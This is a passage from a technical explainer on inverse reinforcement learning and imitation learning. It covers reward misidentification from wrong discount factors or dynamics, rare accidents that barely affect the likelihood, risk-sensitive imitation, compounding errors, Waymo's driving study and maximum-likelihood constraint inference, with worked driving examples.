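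To put numbers on it, suppose the demonstrator's true discount factor is 0.9. The direct step has a reward of 0, the step to the middle has −1 and the last step has 0. The detour is worth 1 less than the direct step, so a soft-optimal demonstrator at temperature 1 goes direct 73.1% of the time. The learner assumes a factor of 0.89. One reward that fits is the true one. Another gives 0 to the direct step, −179 to the step to the middle and +200 to the last step, because

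$$-179 + 0.89 \times 200 = -1$$

Both rewards predict 73.1%, so no amount of data can separate them. If someone then plans with the second reward and the correct discount factor of 0.9, the detour is worth −179 + 180 = +1. The planner therefore prefers the detour, which means an error of 0.01 in the discount factor has reversed the demonstrator's preference.

Errors about transitions have a similar effect if the reward can depend on where the agent ends up. Skalse and Abate use a grid with slippery ice, where an agent that tries to go right moves right, up and right, or down and right with equal probability. One reward might give 1 for each of these moves, while another might give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so an agent on the ice behaves identically under either. On dry ground every move is straight, so the two rewards lead to opposite behaviour.

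The 2024 paper also measures how wrong the inferred reward can be. It uses a distance between rewards that ignores differences that never affect the ranking of policies, including scale. The distance is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate proved that with a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, however small the error, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible, so the inferred reward can be as far from the true one as a typical random reward.

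By a further theorem, no model in which policies vary continuously with the reward can guarantee a distance below 1 after an arbitrarily small error in the observed policy. For example, weights of +0.01 and −0.01 per kilometre rank the three routes in opposite orders, but they give the 2 km route probabilities of 33.0% and 33.7%, so a slight change in the demonstrator's behaviour could reverse the inference. Ruling out tiny rewards does not remove the problem, because a large reward can still consist almost entirely of shaping, with only a tiny part that affects choices.

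### Irrationality or unusual preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't avoid the errors of a fixed demonstrator model by learning the model from behaviour alone. They call the process that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*, written $p$. A planner and a reward $R$ together explain an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. For every policy and every reward, some planner satisfies this equation, such as one that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward is.

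A driver who always takes the 2 km route could therefore be:

- someone who dislikes distance and plans well
- someone who loves distance and always picks the worst route by that standard
- someone who wants nothing and drives this way out of habit
- someone who values each particular turn for its own sake and never looks ahead

Watching the driver in more towns showed whether a driver at a fork valued the turn or the place, but it cannot show whether the driver prefers short routes and plans well or prefers long routes and plans badly. A driver who prefers long routes but always picks the one they like least takes the shortest route on every map. In general, if a planner and reward $(p, R)$ explain the behaviour, so do $-R$ and a planner that minimises any reward $p$ would maximise, and the two pairs make identical predictions everywhere.

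Preferring the simplest of these explanations, as scientists usually would, doesn't identify the demonstrator's reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward. Any pair that explains the policy can be used to compute it, so the pair can't be much simpler than the policy. The habit explanation needs hardly more than a description of the policy, so it is among the simplest possible. Negating both the planner and the reward adds only a few instructions, so a pair with the opposite reward is about as simple as the original.

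The explanation people would accept is probably longer, because it has to include the details of each bias. Armstrong and Mindermann mention experiments on anchoring, in which irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the reason the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The existence of many compatible pairs is a simple theorem, and so is the claim about negated rewards, given a programming language in which negation is short. The claim that the reasonable explanation is more complex is a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument still allows a solution. People often agree about what others want, so they must share assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions* and propose building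 a minimal set of them into the learner.

MaxEnt IRL already makes a strong assumption of this kind, that the planner is soft-optimal. This rules out a demonstrator who likes distance but acts against that preference. It also forced the learner to explain the avoided crossing as a preference for distance, because its model could not represent the demonstrator's ignorance and its features could not represent danger.

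### When the errors stay small

A wrong model may do no harm when the goal is imitation. In the discount example, a planner that repeats the learner's mistake of using 0.89 goes direct 73.1% of the time, as the demonstrator did. The learned reward reproduces the observed policy under the assumed model, so the error cancels if the same model is used to plan from that reward in the same environment. Skalse and Abate accept this and say that their concern is with inferring preferences. The error reappears once someone corrects the discount factor. The cancellation also requires a reward that can fit the behaviour, and the distance-only reward could not fit the behaviour of the drivers who avoided the crossing.

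The negative theorems also describe the worst case over all possible rewards, so a single pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if the pair is as odd as −179 followed by +200. In that construction, the distortion is the error in the discount factor times $x$. If $x$ can't exceed 10, an error of 0.01 shifts the value of the detour by at most 0.1. Skalse and Abate note that restricting the rewards may remove the harmful pairs, and that a model that is robust on a set of likely rewards works whenever the true reward is in that set.

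A short list of features is such a restriction. In the original network, where the two longer routes share their first kilometre, suppose a driver has a weight of −1 per kilometre and discounts each later road by a factor of 0.9. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.89 and uses distance as its only feature infers a weight of about −1.01. The error is negligible because a reward proportional to distance cannot be −179 on one road and +200 on the next.

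But the same restriction caused the failure at the railway crossing, where the reward could only be a multiple of distance and the only multiple that fitted the average had the wrong sign. A flexible reward can represent costs that nobody listed, such as the hazard there, but it also allows large errors when the discount factor or the transitions are wrong. A narrow reward is safer only if the designers are more confident in their features than in their model of the demonstrator.

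### Better models and other data

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) surveys attempts to make models of the demonstrator more realistic. Some versions of IRL account for risk aversion, which is common in people, and for hyperbolic discounting, a particular impatience about short delays that people also seem to show. Chan and colleagues tested many models from psychology and found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. This is more encouraging than the theorems, because it suggests that partial improvements are worth making. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the model of the demonstrator from data in a separate step and reported serious practical difficulties.

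The other option is to use evidence besides demonstrations, such as asking the hundred drivers whether they know about the 2 km route and, if so, why they avoid it. Their answers would show whether they avoid the route because it is dangerous or because they don't know about it, which more trips could not show. However, Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of the questions can change how people assess their own values.

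A common method is to ask people which of two trajectories they prefer. This can reveal a cost that no demonstration shows, since people can judge a trip through the crossing without anyone making it. But misleading correlations can still be a problem. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which the learner still misidentified the true reward after many comparisons. Every way of collecting the preferences was prone to this, including demonstrations that people designed to teach.

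## Dangerous steps too rare to move the likelihood

A learner can have every relevant feature and still act dangerously, because accidents are so rare that they have almost no effect on the likelihood. Unlike with hidden costs, the learner can measure the danger here, but the demonstrations contain no example of it.

### A loss of one nat

Suppose 1,000 recorded trips divide among the three routes in the usual proportions, 665, 245 and 90. On none of them does the driver go around a lowered barrier at a railway crossing, and the learner has a feature that would record it. One model gives this manoeuvre a probability of zero. Another gives it a probability of $\epsilon$ and multiplies the probability of every ordinary trip by $1-\epsilon$. The second model's log-probability for each recorded trip is then lower by

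$$-\log(1-\epsilon) \approx \epsilon$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, the average log-probability falls from −0.833 to −0.834. Over all 1,000 trips, the total log-probability falls by 1 nat (the unit for natural logarithms). If a collision with a train does 10,000 units of damage, the second model's expected damage is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 units per trip, about four times the cost of the driving itself at one unit per kilometre.

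One nat is weak evidence, because it makes the data only 2.7 times as probable under the safe model as under the dangerous one. A useless extra feature would improve the fit by about half a nat on average, just by fitting noise. An error of 0.07 in the weight on distance would lower the log-likelihood by about 1 nat over these trips, but change the average trip by only 30 metres. We therefore cannot tell a harmless error from a deadly one by its effect on the likelihood. The expected harm, $\epsilon D$, depends on the damage, $D$, but the loss of fit, $\epsilon$, does not.

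The best-fitting weight on the manoeuvre is minus infinity, as it was for the crossing that all hundred drivers avoided. Training approaches this value slowly because the gradient for the weight, $-\epsilon$, shrinks as the manoeuvre becomes less likely. Suppose training starts at a weight of zero, with the manoeuvre as likely as all ordinary trips together. Gradient ascent with a step size of 1 then takes about 1,000 steps to bring $\epsilon$ down to one in a thousand, and about a million to bring it to one in a million.

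Researchers often add a penalty on large weights to prevent overfitting, and this penalty stops the process early. With a penalty of $0.00005w^2$, the weight settles at −7.2 and $\epsilon$ at 0.0007, so the expected damage stays at about 7 per trip however long training continues.

### What an accident-free record establishes

If a demonstrator has an accident with probability $p$ on each trip, the probability of $N$ independent trips without one is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest accident rate that the record leaves open at 95% confidence:

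$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

After 1,000 trips without an accident, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean an expected damage of 30 per trip. Showing that the expected damage is below 0.1 would take about 300,000 trips without an accident. The trips also have to be representative, since 1,000 trips on dry roads are little evidence of safety on ice. The Pittsburgh taxi records cover 100,000 miles, so an accident type that occurs once in a million miles had about a one in ten chance of appearing in them.

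This bound applies to the demonstrator. A learner that drives even slightly differently may have a higher accident rate, and measuring that rate requires trips by the learner.

An absence of accidents also does not determine the size of the penalty. Suppose each of the 1,000 trips has 100 steps, and the driver could have gone around a barrier at any of them. The bound on the probability of this manoeuvre is then 3 in 100,000 per step. Under the soft-optimal model, the manoeuvre must be worth at least 10.4 less than the alternative to be that rare. Increasing this difference from 10.4 to 10,000 would improve the total log-likelihood by only 3 nats, so the data hardly distinguish a driver who mildly dislikes the manoeuvre from one who would never consider it.

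### Small probabilities at every step

When one of two actions is worth $\Delta$ less than the other, a soft-optimal policy still takes it with probability $1/(1+e^{\Delta})$. For $\Delta = 5$, this is 0.0067, which sounds safe. But over 100 steps, the chance of taking the worse action at least once is

$$1 - (1-0.0067)^{100} = 0.49$$

To keep the chance of a dangerous action over $T$ steps below $\delta$, the gap has to be about $\log(T/\delta)$. For 100 steps and a 1% chance, the gap is 9.2. With ten dangerous actions to avoid at every step, it is 11.5.

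The required gap grows only logarithmically, so a reward that reflected the true damage would easily provide a large enough gap. In the risky-path example, a penalty of 100 made the shortcut's probability about $10^{-22}$. Slow training and penalties on large weights create the danger by making the learned gaps much smaller than the true ones.

### Always taking the best action

An obvious remedy is to use the soft-optimal model only for learning, then always take the action with the highest learned value. If the learned values rank the two actions correctly, this reduces the 49% chance of a mistake to zero.

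However, a greedy planner's choices depend on the size of the learned penalties whenever it must weigh a risk against a benefit. Suppose the learned penalty for an accident is 10.4 and the true one is 10,000. A new shortcut saves 1 km but has a 1% chance of causing an accident. Under the learned reward, the expected penalty is 0.104 and the shorter distance adds 1, so the greedy planner takes the shortcut every time. The true expected penalty is 100 per trip. A soft-optimal policy with the same learned reward would take the shortcut 71% of the time, so acting greedily makes accidents more likely here.

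Choosing the best of many options also favours those whose rewards the learner has overestimated. If 1,000 routes are equally good and their learned rewards have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the top-ranked route's learned reward will be about 3.2 too high. The errors are likely to be largest for routes that nobody demonstrated.

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also does not hold for the greedy policy, because it always takes the 2 km route and so no longer matches the drivers' average of 2.425 km. If the learned weight had the wrong sign, the policy would always take the 4 km route.

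Halving the temperature doubles every gap, so a gap of 5 becomes 10 and the chance of a mistake over 100 steps falls from 49% to 0.5%. But it also doubles the effect of every error in the learned reward.

### Equal averages, different worst cases

A model can match the demonstrators' average feature counts exactly and still differ from them in risk. Suppose drivers can take either a valley road or a mountain pass. The valley road always adds 10 minutes to the trip. The pass usually adds nothing, but on 1% of trips snow traps the driver for 1,000 minutes, so it also adds 10 minutes on average. A hundred drivers all take the valley road because they dread being trapped.

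If delay is the only feature, the two roads have the same expected reward at every weight, so causal-entropy IRL gives each road a probability of one half. The model's expected delay of 10 minutes matches the drivers' exactly, so the gradient is zero and more demonstrations don't change the model. As with the broken barrier, only checking the likelihood would reveal the problem, since the model gives 100 valley trips a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

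A common measure of such risks is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average outcome in the worst fraction of cases. For the worst tenth of trips, it is 10 minutes on the valley road and 100 minutes on the pass. For the worst hundredth, it is still 10 minutes on the valley road but 1,000 minutes on the pass.

Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018) proved in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that a learner can nearly match the demonstrator on average but differ much more in the worst runs. If their occupancy measures are within a distance $\delta$ of each other, their CVaRs for the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs can still differ by $\delta/\alpha$ or more. For the worst 1% of runs, that is 100 times the distance the learner has minimised.

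A feature that records being trapped would separate the two roads. But travelers are trapped on only 1% of trips over the pass, so the feature's weight has to reach −500 before the valley road is worth 5 more than the pass.

*Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) instead proposes matching the whole distribution of total rewards. It measures the mismatch by the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies each bit of misplaced probability by how far it has to move. In the railway example, 0.001 of the probability is misplaced by 10,000 units, so the distance is about 10, the same as the expected damage. Unlike likelihood, this measure takes the size of the harm into account.

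The learner then needs a richer kind of policy. A driver's attitude to risk may depend on how the trip has gone so far, so that a driver who is already late takes the pass and one who is on time does not. A policy that depends only on the current state and time step can't reproduce this. Lazzati and Metelli proved that adding one input, the reward collected so far, is enough. Their main algorithms require the demonstrator's reward to be known, though, and that reward is what IRL is meant to find. They also describe a version for unknown rewards, which requires known transition probabilities.

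### Inferring caution from precautions

Demonstrations can reveal how much people fear an accident even if no accident happens, because people take precautions. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues used this in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, in a driving game with ten participants. Each participant followed another car as closely as possible, with a large penalty for running into it. Every two seconds, the leading car switched to a random manoeuvre, with a 2.5% chance of slowing down sharply. Some participants dropped back just before each switch and then closed the gap again, while others stayed close throughout.

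The model assumes that a person judges an uncertain cost $Z$ by its worst average over a set $\mathcal{P}$ of probability distributions:

$$\rho(Z) = \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[Z]$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the true distribution, the person is risk-neutral, as ordinary IRL assumes. If it contains every distribution, the person prepares for the worst case. A driver who allows for any chance from 1% to 5% of being trapped treats the pass as a 50-minute delay, and so prefers the valley road. The learner infers both the set and the cost function from the demonstrations.

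With one minute of training data per person, this risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better than a risk-neutral one for eight of the ten participants, by up to about 30%. But for one participant its error was about twice as large, 11.6 against 5.6. This outlier cancels most of the gain in the average error over all ten, which was 5.9 for the risk-sensitive model and 6.0 for the risk-neutral one. Majumdar and colleagues suggested that this participant's data were too few to narrow down the set.

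*Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up, used a more realistic simulator and compared a risk-sensitive model with MaxEnt IRL as the risk-neutral baseline. The risk-sensitive model reduced the error in predicted distance for all ten participants, by 2.6% to 22.0% and by 10.6% on average. The largest gain was for a very cautious driver, who behaved as if the leading car would brake with a probability of 50% to 85%, when the true figure was 30%. At a moment when the two cars were close, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 0.89 to this driver braking, and the driver did brake. The most probable trajectories under the MaxEnt model brought the cars even closer together.

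The two models had learned nearly the same weights for this driver, so the improvement came from modelling the attitude to risk. But the participants did not know the probabilities, so neither experiment can show whether the driver disliked risk or overestimated how often the leader braked. A system that serves the driver should respect a dislike of risk but correct a mistaken belief.

### When the imitator's worst runs are worse

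A learner may also be riskier than its demonstrator because it imitates imperfectly. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) examined GAIL, the adversarial method that matches occupancy measures, on five simulated robots and found that GAIL's policies often had more very bad runs than the demonstrator. Their method, RAIL, adds a CVaR term to GAIL's objective so that training also improves the worst runs. The table gives the average score in the worst tenth of runs, where higher is better.

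| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL did better than GAIL on every task, but each figure averages only the worst tenth of 50 runs, or about five. Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code and did not see such poor results. This did not surprise them, because the simulated robots obey deterministic physics and only the policy adds randomness. They also reported an error in RAIL's published gradient, and pointed out that RAIL compares the learner's worst runs with the demonstrator's average, so it does not account for how much risk the demonstrator accepted.

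They then added noise to the tasks and compared GAIL, a corrected RAIL and their own method, which matches the demonstrator's tail as well as its average. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, GAIL averaged 296 against the demonstrator's 333, or 89%. In the worst 30% of runs, GAIL averaged only 109 against the demonstrator's 294, or 37%, while RAIL averaged 163 and the new method 208. On two walking robots the differences were smaller, and most were within the margin of error.

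These methods need more data than ordinary imitation because only the runs in the tail provide information about it. Lacotte and colleagues used 100 demonstrations to study the worst 30% of runs. Studying the worst 0.1% this way would be far harder.

### Few examples of recovery

Experts seldom get into near-accidents, so their demonstrations rarely show how to get out of one. Suppose an expert driver is close to an accident on one step in 10,000. A record of 100,000 steps then contains about ten examples. A learner that responds correctly only half the time in these states has an average log-loss only 0.00007 higher (0.0001 × 0.69) than one that always responds correctly. But the learner may need to recover from near-accidents more often than the expert did, because its own mistakes lead to them.

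This is why compounding errors are a classic worry in behavioural cloning. Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived the quadratic bound behind this worry in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which a learner predicts each item of a two-valued sequence from the previous item. During training it always sees the correct previous item. Afterwards it has to use its own predictions, so one mistake makes all later items wrong until a second mistake reverses it. With an error rate of 1%, the expected number of wrong items in a sequence of 100 is 29, compared with 1 if the learner still saw the correct previous item each time.

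Their remedy, DAgger, repeats three steps over many rounds. The learner acts, the expert labels each state it reaches with the correct action, and the learner trains on all the data so far, which now covers its own mistakes. If a single wrong action adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, and the learner errs at a rate of $e$ in the states it reaches itself, the extra cost over $T$ steps is at most $uTe$. The value of $u$ is small for drifting out of a lane, because the expert can steer back, but very large for driving in front of a train, so DAgger's guarantee is weakest for the most serious mistakes. DAgger also has to let the learner get into dangerous states to collect labels for them, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a public road.

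A learned reward can help, because a planner rewarded for staying in the lane can work out how to return to it without a demonstration. But the learned reward for near-accidents still comes from the same few examples, or from extrapolation.

The bound for log-loss cloning from Foster and colleagues, which weakened the case for quadratic growth, is also informative about rare accidents. For a deterministic expert, $n$ demonstrations and a family of $|\Pi|$ policies that includes the expert's, the cloned policy's expected reward falls short by at most

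$$8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The number of steps does not appear, but $R$, the range of possible total rewards, does. The proof bounds the probability that the learner ever departs from the expert's actions during a run, and then assumes that any departure can cost the full range. It can ignore how errors accumulate because it already treats the first one as the worst possible.

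Suppose there are a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$. If total rewards vary by at most 1, the bound is 0.14. If an accident can reduce the total reward by 10,000, the bound is about 1,400, and getting it below 1 would take 1.4 million demonstrations. Foster and colleagues found that lengthening a simulated walking task or an Atari game did not make cloning worse when total rewards stayed within a fixed range. This is good evidence that errors need not compound, but it does not reduce the data needed when a single error can be catastrophic.

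If the expert sometimes varies their actions, as MaxEnt IRL assumes, the bound on the shortfall decreases more slowly, as $1/\sqrt n$. Foster and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the policies, even access to an expert who answers questions during training can't improve on log-loss cloning in the worst case. They add that such access probably does help in practice, and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

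### Hard scenes in recorded driving

Researchers at Waymo, the self-driving car company, measured how imitation performs as scenes become more dangerous. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A classifier scored each segment by how likely an existing planner was to have a collision or near miss there. The researchers then compared four methods in simulation:

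- behavioural cloning
- MGAIL, a relative of GAIL that trains through the simulator
- SAC, a reinforcement learning method that uses a hand-written reward and no demonstrations
- BC-SAC, which combines cloning with that reward

A simple reward penalised the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. A run counted as a failure if the car touched anything or left the road. The table shows the failure rate, and the distance covered compared with the expert, after training on the hardest tenth of the segments.

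| Method | Hardest 1% of scenes | Hardest 10% | All scenes | Distance covered, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than cloning. Over all scenes, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC and covered more distance. The penalty therefore helped most where demonstrations were scarce, as expected if the likelihood gave those scenes too little weight. Some of the gain may also come from more hesitant driving, since BC-SAC covered only 88% of the expert's distance.

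Increasing the share of hard scenes in the training data helped even without a reward. Cloning trained on all the segments failed in 9.74% of the hardest scenes. Training only on the hardest tenth reduced this to 5.79%. Using only the hardest hundredth raised it again to 7.66%, probably because too little data remained.

Lu and colleagues also classified 40 failures of each of the two best methods. The car clipped another object while moving in 16 of MGAIL's failures and 8 of BC-SAC's. They suggest that an imitator without a penalty for collisions is insensitive to small collisions in otherwise realistic driving. A path that passes ten centimetres too close to a parked car is almost identical to a demonstrated one.

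In another 15 of BC-SAC's 40 failures, compared with 6 of MGAIL's, a simulated car hit the learner's car because the simulated car was replaying a recording and could not react. Real drivers might have braked, so the simulation may understate BC-SAC's advantage. The failure rates are for 2022 models, not current self-driving cars. The comparison is still useful because all the methods had access to the same driving records, and the largest improvement in the hardest scenes came from adding information about harm that the records did not contain.

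## Learning forbidden steps from the same likelihood

If drivers never cross a railway at a broken barrier, even though it would save them a kilometre, something is probably stopping them. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this inference into an algorithm based on the MaxEnt model. They assume a known reward and search for *constraints*, which are states, actions or features that the demonstrator never allows, whatever the reward. Adding a constraint immediately gives the forbidden step a probability of exactly zero, whereas gradient ascent moves a penalty only slowly toward minus infinity.

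*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) had already used the idea without a likelihood. Chou and colleagues sampled trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrated ones, and inferred that each must break some unknown rule. They argued that in safety-critical settings an explicit unsafe set is more useful than a penalty that only discourages entering it. But many unsafe sets can usually explain the same demonstrations, and Scobee and Sastry wanted a principled way to rank them.

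### The most probable trips that nobody took

Let $C$ be a set of forbidden state-action pairs, and let $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ avoids all of them and 0 otherwise. The MaxEnt model becomes

$$P(\tau\mid C) = \frac{\exp(R(\tau))\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C) = \sum_{\tau'} \exp(R(\tau'))\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau')$$

If no demonstration breaks $C$, the average log-probability of the demonstrations is their average reward minus $\log Z(C)$. The reward is fixed, so the only way to improve the fit is to shrink $Z(C)$ by ruling out trajectories. Let $p(C)$ be the probability that the unconstrained model gives to the trajectories that $C$ rules out. Then $Z(C) = (1-p(C))\,Z$, and each demonstration's log-probability rises by

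$$-\log\big(1-p(C)\big)$$

The best constraint is therefore the one that rules out the most probable trajectories without ruling out any demonstration.

Of the hundred drivers who avoided the broken barrier, 70 took the 3 km route and 30 took the 4 km route. Suppose earlier trips have established that their weight is −1 per kilometre. Without a constraint, the model gives the 2 km route a probability of 66.5%, and the drivers' trips have an average log-probability of −1.708. Forbidding the 2 km route raises this average by $-\ln(0.335) = 1.09$ nats per trip, to −0.613. Forbidding a step that occurs on only one trip in a thousand under the model gains 0.001 nats per trip.

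With 3 nats of evidence, the data are about 20 times as probable with the constraint as without it. Three trips provide that much evidence that the 2 km route is forbidden, but the rarer step requires 3,000 trips. The amount of harm does not enter the calculation, as with the rare accidents in the previous section, so the method quickly finds dangerous steps that are tempting but misses those that are not.

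Failing to learn a constraint does no harm while the learner has no reason to violate it, but people learn constraints largely to reuse them in new tasks, where it may have one. Suppose a 9 km route crosses the same railway by an unguarded farm track. At a weight of −1, the model gives this route a probability of 0.0006, so the commuters' records provide almost no evidence about whether the crossing is forbidden. If the learner must later deliver a parcel to the farm, the track may be the shortest way, and the learned constraints will not forbid the crossing.

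We also can't tell from a missing trip why nobody took it. Scobee and Sastry describe a general model of cars that includes speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². A particular car may stay below 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and below 4 m/s² because its engine can't accelerate it any faster. The algorithm treats both limits as constraints. It would also forbid the 2 km route if the hundred drivers had never heard of it.

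### Adding one constraint at a time

If the learner may forbid any combination of state-action pairs, it always fits the demonstrations best by forbidding every pair that does not appear in them. Each extra ban removes some probability from $Z(C)$ without ruling out any demonstrated trajectory. Given ten taxi trips in Pittsburgh, the learner would forbid almost all of the map's 900,000 transitions.

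Scobee and Sastry considered restricting the search to a library of plausible constraints, or penalising large sets. A penalty would require comparing exponentially many combinations. They chose a greedy search instead, in which each candidate is a single state, action or feature:

1. Calculate the probability, under the constraints found so far, that a trajectory involves each candidate at least once.
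2. Drop the candidates that appear in any demonstration, and pick the most probable of the rest.
3. Add it if doing so lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the demonstrations to the model by more than a set threshold. Otherwise stop.

The first step needs a change to the 2008 forward pass, which counts how often a feature occurs. If 10% of trips use a road and each uses it five times, the expected count is 0.5, but forbidding the road rules out only 10% of trips. The new forward pass tracks which trips have already had the feature and counts each of them only once.

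Choosing one constraint at a time can miss the best combination. Scobee and Sastry proved that after $i$ rounds, the greedy set rules out at least $1-\left(\frac{i-1}{i}\right)^i$ times as much probability as the best set of $i$ constraints. That is 75% for two constraints and never less than 63%. The guarantee is weaker for log-likelihood. If the best pair rules out 99% of the unconstrained model's trajectories, it gains 4.6 nats per trip, while the greedy pair is guaranteed only to rule out 74% and gain 1.4 nats.

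The stopping rule has a larger effect on safety. Adding a constraint lowers the divergence by exactly $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the trajectories the model still expects that the constraint rules out. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used, the algorithm adds a constraint only if $p$ is more than 9.5%. They measured divergence because it doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations, and they set the threshold to prevent overfitting. So the algorithm would never forbid a dangerous step that the model expects in 5% of trips, even after a million demonstrated trips that avoided it.

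The algorithm also can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. If one driver in a thousand goes around a lowered barrier, the constrained model gives that trip a probability of zero, so the algorithm discards the rule that the other 999 followed. A finite penalty would still be compatible with the data, because it would make the trip unlikely rather than impossible.

### A grid and sixteen walkers

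Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid, where an agent had to get from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right by a short path. From 100 simulated demonstrations, it correctly identified one feature constraint, one action constraint and one state constraint. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would rarely make that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations was little evidence of a ban.

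They repeated the test with different numbers of demonstrations and different thresholds. With more demonstrations, the model inferred fewer false constraints. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the demonstrations closely but many of its constraints were false, so a close fit again did not prove that the explanation was correct.

The second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The researchers divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the reward by ordinary MaxEnt IRL from walks across the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm correctly inferred that something was in the middle of the floor. It missed some blocked squares, though the squares it marked made those unlikely to be visited, and it wrongly marked three free squares. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle but might also have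 marked more free squares.

This is a favourable case, because people crossing the room would walk straight through the obstacle's position if it weren't there. The earlier walks also gave the researchers a reward that the obstacle had not influenced. Few real datasets include behaviour recorded before the constraint existed.

### Constraints when outcomes are random

On ice, an agent may be unable to obey a rule against ever entering a dangerous square, because any step near it can slip. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) therefore uses *chance constraints*, which forbid an action only if its probability of leading into the square exceeds a limit $\psi$. For each candidate square, the learner picks the lowest limit that permits everything the demonstrators did and leaves at least one legal action in every neighbouring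 square. The learned limit therefore estimates how much risk the demonstrators accepted.

They also replaced the 2008 formula with the causal-entropy model. For a candidate constraint, let $F(s)$ be the ratio of $\exp V(s)$ with the constraint to $\exp V(s)$ without it. It satisfies

$$F(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\Phi(s,a)\,\exp\big(\mathbb{E}[\log F(s')\mid s,a]\big)\Big]$$

where $\pi$ is the policy under the existing constraints and $\Phi$ is 1 if the candidate permits the action and 0 if not. The best candidate has the smallest $F$ at the starting state. If outcomes are certain, $F$ there is the probability of a trajectory that respects the constraint, so the gain is the same as before. One backward pass computes the ratio for all candidates.

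McPherson and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in one of the other seven directions. With 100 demonstrations and a fixed limit of 0.25, the first five constraints the algorithm picked were correct. The sixth was a false constraint on the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, and the algorithm still had not detected true constraints outside that area.

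These small risks still add up over a trip. On this grid, each step alongside a forbidden square carries a 1.4% chance of slipping into it, far below the limit, but the chance of slipping at least once in 20 such steps is 25%.

### Constraints as neural networks

Checking each candidate separately is impossible when a robot has a continuum of states. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the list with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, which outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). A trajectory's score is its exponentiated reward multiplied by $\zeta_\theta$ at every step. The gradient of the log-likelihood has the familiar two parts:

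$$\nabla L(\theta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i \nabla\log\zeta_\theta(\tilde\tau_i) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

where $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product over the trajectory and $\pi_\theta$ is a policy trained under the current constraints. Without further restrictions, the network would learn to forbid everything unseen, so they added a penalty that pulls its outputs toward 1. This approach, inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL), doesn't require known transition probabilities.

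In one test, an agent earned points for driving onto certain squares of a racetrack. An agent that knew only this reward stepped back and forth on one square. Agents that also learned from demonstrations of complete laps went around the track. In two other tests, simulated robots could run backwards more easily than forwards, but a rule forbade them from going back more than three units. ICRL matched the demonstrators' performance in all three tests.

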